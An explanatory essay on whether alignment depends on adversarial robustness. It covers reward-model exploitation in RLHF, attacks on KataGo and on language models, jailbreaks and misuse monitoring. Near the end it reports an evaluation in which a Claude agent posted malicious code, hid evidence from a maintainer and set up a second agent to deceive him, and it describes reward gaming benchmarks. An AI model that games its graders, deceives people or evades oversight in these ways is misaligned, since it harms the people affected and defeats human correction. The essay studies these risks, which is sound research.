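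Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a much wider range of changes. Shah strongly agreed too, but suggested "fragile correlation" as a better name for these patterns, because they hold on new data of the same kind and fail only when the kind of data changes. That year, Hendrycks and others made the point without any attacker by collecting unaltered photographs that common networks get wrong, such as one of a dragonfly on a yellow plastic shovel that a network classified as a banana. Ordinary adversarial training barely improved results on these photographs.

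Gilmer and Hendrycks' version of the claim is more useful for alignment. A system that acts in the world will encounter new kinds of situations whether or not anyone attacks it, and its test score is a poor guide to which of the correlations it relies on will still hold in them.

### Can more compute iron out the squiggles?

In 2018, before these experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano argued about whether such mismatches would go away, as part of a dispute over Christiano's plan to build capable, aligned systems step by step out of weaker ones. Yudkowsky explained part of his worry in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He argued that it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Training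 a system to pass the first check therefore rewards the wanted behaviour without ruling out hidden side behaviour.

In the later exchange, he predicted that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, would always leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. He meant inputs that, like adversarial examples, look typical but produce behaviour nobody intended. He wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount people could obtain. He didn't expect Ian Goodfellow or anyone else to have a competitive method without exploitable squiggles by the time people tried to build human-level AI, but he would still have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it.

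Christiano thought that networks were probably just too small to resist adversarial examples. Classifying every slightly changed image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He guessed that adversarial training would work with a big enough network and enough data.

He also didn't think alignment required an exact match with human judgement. He hoped to train a system to stay well away from anything irreversible, so that it never fails catastrophically, and to correct smaller errors with further training. He thought alignment methods had a more than one in three chance of scaling up cleanly, and believed Yudkowsky was over 90% sure they would not.

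If Christiano is right, networks should keep becoming more robust as they grow and train on more data, and the attacks that still work should increasingly be ones that also affect people. If Yudkowsky is right, a capable search will keep finding inputs on which people and the network clearly disagree.

Results on CIFAR-10 partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Bigger networks and more data have raised robust accuracy a great deal, as Christiano would expect. But reaching human level by scale alone is projected to take an impractical amount of compute, and Yudkowsky's claim was about practical amounts.

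### Attacks that work on people

A more direct test is to show people the attacks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked one ordinary and several adversarially trained versions of the same network, then showed the altered images to online participants for a fifth of a second. The participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The largest changes had an ℓ2 length of 30 across 150,528 pixel values, or typically about 20 of 255 brightness steps per value. Random noise of that size rarely affects what people see.

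Gaziv and colleagues found that images altered to fool a robust network changed about 90% of people's answers, while those altered to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not have this effect. The method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet, with people choosing the target category 55% of the time.

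Christiano's view predicts this much better than Yudkowsky's. An attack on an ordinary network exploits patterns that people miss, while an attack on a robust one has to add something to the picture that people recognise. If the attack makes a picture of a dog look like a crab to people, a network that answers "crab" has arguably made no mistake, and the picture isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

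In a 2024 essay, LessWrong writer Zack Davis took the result as encouraging for Christiano's side. The argument is that if squiggles are useful patterns that people happen not to use, adversarial training can teach a network to ignore them.

The match is still incomplete, because people needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network did for the same effect. Many smaller changes therefore still fool the network but not the person, and training against larger changes didn't clearly close this gap. Gaziv and colleagues also tested whether attacks on a network carry over to people, which is an easier test to pass than Yudkowsky's. He asked whether a determined search can find disagreements, and a search by Reznik and colleagues found some in 2026.

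Shah had made a related distinction in issue 68 of the newsletter when discussing a follow-up by Ilyas's group. The group adjusted one image until a robust network's internal response matched its response to another, and the two images looked alike to people. Shah accepted this as evidence that the network doesn't confuse images that look very different. He was less convinced that its features mean the same thing as human ones. The group said that increasing a "stripes" feature added stripes to the animal but not the background, but when Shah tried it, much of the background became striped too.

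Whether the remaining gap will close depends partly on its cause, and recent papers disagree about that. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point to networks storing more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts overlap, so a change aimed at one disturbs others. In artificial tasks where the researchers controlled the overlap, it was enough on its own to create adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further, treating overlap as a major cause, perhaps the main one. If so, a larger network might have room to keep its concepts apart, which would support Christiano's view, unless the network used that room to store more concepts.

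*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) is less encouraging. It argues that the set of images a network assigns to a given category extends in a very large number of directions, and that removing adversarial examples may require reducing that number. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that most networks of a standard design for images are vulnerable to small perturbations. Patterns in any particular dataset would be hard pressed to explain a result that general, so it fits better with Nakkiran's account of bugs than with Ilyas's account of features.

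A commenter on Davis's essay objected that, whatever causes adversarial examples, adversarial training needs a defined set of attacks and a true label for each attacked input. Allowing only small changes supplies both for photographs, but neither is available when the input is a plan to change the world. Gaziv's experiment also relied on people recognizing what a picture shows in a fifth of a second, and nobody can judge a complex plan that quickly.

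Christiano's more modest aim would make labelling easier, since a judge would only have to say whether an action is catastrophic. Another participant in the 2018 exchange doubted that this question can be separated from the rest of the task. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, all of its reasoning is partly about avoiding catastrophe, and many small misjudgements in the same direction could together cause one.

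## Whether alignment methods need adversarial robustness

Christiano's plan to correct small errors with further training requires someone or something to spot them. People are too slow and expensive to judge every output of a large model, so developers train other models to do much of the judging. If those models are as easy to fool as image classifiers, their mistakes could spread to the systems they help to train.

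### The argument from helper models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR AI, develops this worry into a four-step argument about most existing alignment methods.

1. Most methods rely on a helper, a machine-learning system that trains or checks the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The main model then trains to get high scores from the reward model.
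2. This training is a search for answers that score well, whether or not they are good. An attack on an image classifier searches in much the same way for pixels that raise the loss.
3. Every current system that does anything non-trivial has inputs that fool it, and a moderately resourced attacker can find them.
4. The search will therefore reach some answers that the reward model likes and people would reject, and training will reinforce them. The main model doesn't have to intend any of this, because a simple optimisation process is enough.

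Reward models do give high scores to gibberish, and developers already take precautions against it. The usual training objective for the main model is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a copy from before this training. The KL term measures how far the two models' answers have diverged, and β sets how much that counts. The penalty does a similar job to ε in an image attack, keeping the search close to ordinary answers, where the reward model is more reliable. A large β also limits how much the main model can learn.

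The risk depends on whether the main system is able to exploit the helper and whether it gains anything by doing so. FAR AI rated five kinds of method on its own judgement:

| Method | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them | Medium | High | High |
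| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification: copies of an imitation-trained model work together, and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Repeated audits can let through a model that isn't any safer, although auditing tools look less vulnerable because the main system doesn't train on their results. A company is unlikely to scrap an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each new attempt may produce a model that passes without being safer.

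FAR AI counted robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which allows for smaller failures such as losing 10% in a trade. It gave a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI, 45% that it happens afterwards and 35% that it never does, which leaves an 80% chance that helpers will still be exploitable when transformative AI arrives. FAR AI saw cryptography as a hopeful precedent, because codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades until designers produced ones that have held up. It still favoured research on alignment methods that tolerate exploitable helpers, because robustness research had made only modest progress despite a great deal of attention.

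### Correction by people

A commenter on LessWrong argued that ordinary RLHF does not need robust reward models. Suppose the main model starts to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. If people keep rating fresh answers, they will mark the nonsense down, and training on their ratings will correct the reward model. It will still have other weak spots, but it only has to be accurate on the answers that the current main model gives. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human ratings, and sample efficiency tends to improve as models grow. The commenter also expected such failures to appear early and do little harm, and thought companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

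A participant who defended FAR AI's position agreed that the reward model doesn't need to end up robust, since the main model is the product. The first objection was that if each rating fixes only one weak spot, the number of ratings needed could grow exponentially, and people might as well grade the main model directly. That number could also jump once training has to teach skills beyond those of the best humans, instead of bringing out what the model already knows. The second objection was that a period of wrong rewards could strengthen some part of the model that works against people's interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might teach it to fool the training process.

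The commenter's case is strong for tasks that people can judge, and the success of RLHF in commercial products supports it. As the commenter stated, the case holds only if the model cannot fool the people either. Scalable oversight exists because that condition will be hard to meet on difficult tasks.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether a more robust reward model helps in practice in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. During training, they penalised the reward model whenever an altered answer, such as one with words swapped or an irrelevant sentence added, scored higher than the original. Training against one kind of alteration often failed to protect against others, as also happens with images, but training against a combination worked better. Language models trained with the resulting reward models exploited them less and were better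 aligned. FAR AI's argument predicts this, but the commenter could reply that more human ratings would have achieved the same.

### Superhuman Go programs

FAR AI's third step would fail if sufficiently capable systems were naturally robust. Go programs seemed good candidates for this robustness because they play far better than people and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

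In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by playing against a frozen copy of it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

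When Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a second attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. Trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, this attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker loses to most amateurs, but human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

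In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat them all. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had been starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after further training that used 8% of the compute spent on the defence. For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final KataGo's compute, then won 81% of games against it, even though KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. The third defence used a different type of neural network in the program, which still lost to ring attacks.

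The nine rounds resemble the cycle of correction in the LessWrong dispute, and their results partly support each side. KataGo quickly learned to beat each round's attacker more than 95% of the time, so the corrections worked. But a person would see the new ring attacks as minor variations on the old ones, while KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. This is the resource-intensive kind of learning that worried FAR AI's defender. The test was also harsher than RLHF with frequent ratings, because the last attacker could train at length against a program that no longer changed.

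### Language models and scale

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language model extremely reliable at one task. It trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then trained it further on examples built to fool it. Redwood used "adversarial example" to mean any text the classifier wrongly accepted, however the text was made. This confused a reader who was used to the narrower meaning, an input altered by small changes.

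Redwood wanted a system that never let a description of an injury through, and said the result fell well short. Failures occurred even in random samples, and adversarial training didn't make them rarer. After about 40 minutes of trying, a team member wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Redwood said poor choices in its own training process could explain the result, so it didn't take this as proof that the approach can't work.

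The model may have been too small, as Christiano had suggested of image classifiers in 2018. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025), a FAR AI study, tested two families of language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion adjustable weights. Most of the tasks were classification tasks with clear right answers, such as spotting spam. The main attack adds ten tokens, or word fragments, to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for these tokens, tries them, keeps the best and repeats.

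Without safety training, the effect of size varied by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost always against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth its size. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Two tasks used human preference data of the kind used to train reward models, so they bear most directly on the helper argument. In the newer model family, larger models were somewhat more robust on the harmlessness task but not clearly so on the helpfulness task.

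Adversarial training gave steadier gains. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, though more compute, and often coped better with new types of attack. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, because doubling the compute on both sides raised the attack's success rate. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) said that defence needed orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and that the balance didn't change much with size. The 2025 version of the paper gives a more hopeful result, that the attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow and might eventually reverse, but this is an extrapolation from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

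*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. Larger models took more compute to attack, but their resistance didn't necessarily improve in proportion, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

### The argument from misuse

In 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued that robustness deserved more effort and funding because it could help prevent misuse. Future models may be able to help someone cause a catastrophe, and companies train models to refuse such requests. Jailbreaks get around the refusals, and a decade of research suggests that there is unlikely to be an easy fix. The argument applies to models that companies run on their own servers, since anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away.

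A commenter replied that a company could make this kind of misuse very difficult with models no more robust than those of 2023. It could verify customers' identities, monitor their use with several different models, have people review the most suspicious requests, and ban or report offenders. A person probing for weaknesses would risk losing the account before finding one. If a harmful project needs 100 requests and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

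That calculation treats each request as independent. Someone who finds a wording that fools the monitors may be able to use it every time, so the plan relies heavily on preventing trial and error. O'Gara pointed out that the monitors are also models that people can attack. He estimated that having people read everything instead would cost between about $6 and $19 a month for each user of a $20 subscription. Both agreed that better robustness would make monitoring cheaper and more reliable, but they disagreed about whether safety depends on robustness. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a scheme.

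### Lessons from the field's record

The researcher Alex Ray remembered whole rooms of conference posters on attacks that make small changes to inputs, nearly all of them presented as helping with safety or alignment. Ray thought the work was "over-hyped as AI Safety in ways that were just plain wrong". Adversarial training fixes the errors that researchers can find and leaves the ones they can't see. Ray also suspected that it adds new weaknesses while removing old ones, because training against one attack often gives little protection from another. Ray acknowledged that this was a guess, and still thought some of the work belonged in a broad toolkit.

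Stanislav Fort, who wrote the LessWrong post comparing vision attacks with alignment, drew the opposite conclusion from the same slow progress. He argued that researchers should solve the vision problem first because it is easier to study, with clear goals and established benchmarks. He rejected adversarial training because he saw it as patching failures one by one. With a colleague, he proposed a defence inspired by biology that combines a network's predictions for an image at several resolutions. They reported that it matched or beat the best published robustness results with a hundredth or less of the compute. Later in 2024, a group that included Carlini re-tested the defence and found that it had mainly hidden the gradient, as many earlier defences had. Standard adaptive attacks removed most of its apparent robustness. Fort's argument for working on the problem doesn't depend on this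 defence, but the re-test makes the problem look harder to solve than he hoped.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed alignment researchers how such mistakes happen. His example was a defence, published at a leading computer-security conference, that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When its designers attacked it, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested, which should have warned them that the attack was pushing the wrong way. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

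He said image defences are the easy case because he can tell within two days whether one works, which he thought nobody could do for a language model. Text may turn out to be easier to defend because it gives an attacker fewer options than pixels do, but "never explain how to build a bomb" is not a mathematical function that an attack can optimise. He advised choosing alignment problems that don't require solving adversarial examples. FAR AI had reached much the same conclusion when it favoured methods that tolerate exploitable helpers.

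Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain why older safeguards against bad testing don't apply to language models. If an unlimited attack on an image model fails, that is a sign that the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, and people still find jailbreaks that those attacks miss, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful, and some of these judges do little better than guessing. Such a judge is a helper, so the problem FAR AI described also affects how robustness is measured. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on openly available models that others can check.

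### Models that game their graders

In November 2026 Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards models for scoring well, not for helping people. Field adds that models are learning to game the grading.

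Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as a user of the software and argue that the request was reasonable.

This evidence seems to strengthen the second step of FAR AI's argument, that training optimizes for the score and not what the score is meant to measure. It has less bearing on whether robust helpers would solve the problem. The maintainer wasn't grading the agent, so the incident doesn't show a reward model failing. It does show a model trying to deceive a person who could have stopped it. This is a problem for the LessWrong reply, because correction works only while people can tell what the model has done. A reward model that perfectly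 predicted the ratings of deceived people would reward the deception.

In other cases, the grader isn't a neural network. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward gaming, includes a task in which an agent must win a game of Go against KataGo from a favourable position. The agent can access files and send requests to other software, and only a resignation by KataGo counts as a win. An agent that won by some means other than good play would be exploiting a gap in the rules, which adversarial training of a helper wouldn't close.

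In the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, an interview, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and improving graders will work for the next few generations of models. Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves as progress accelerates. People would then need a way to tell a real solution from one that only looks convincing, possibly with help from other models.
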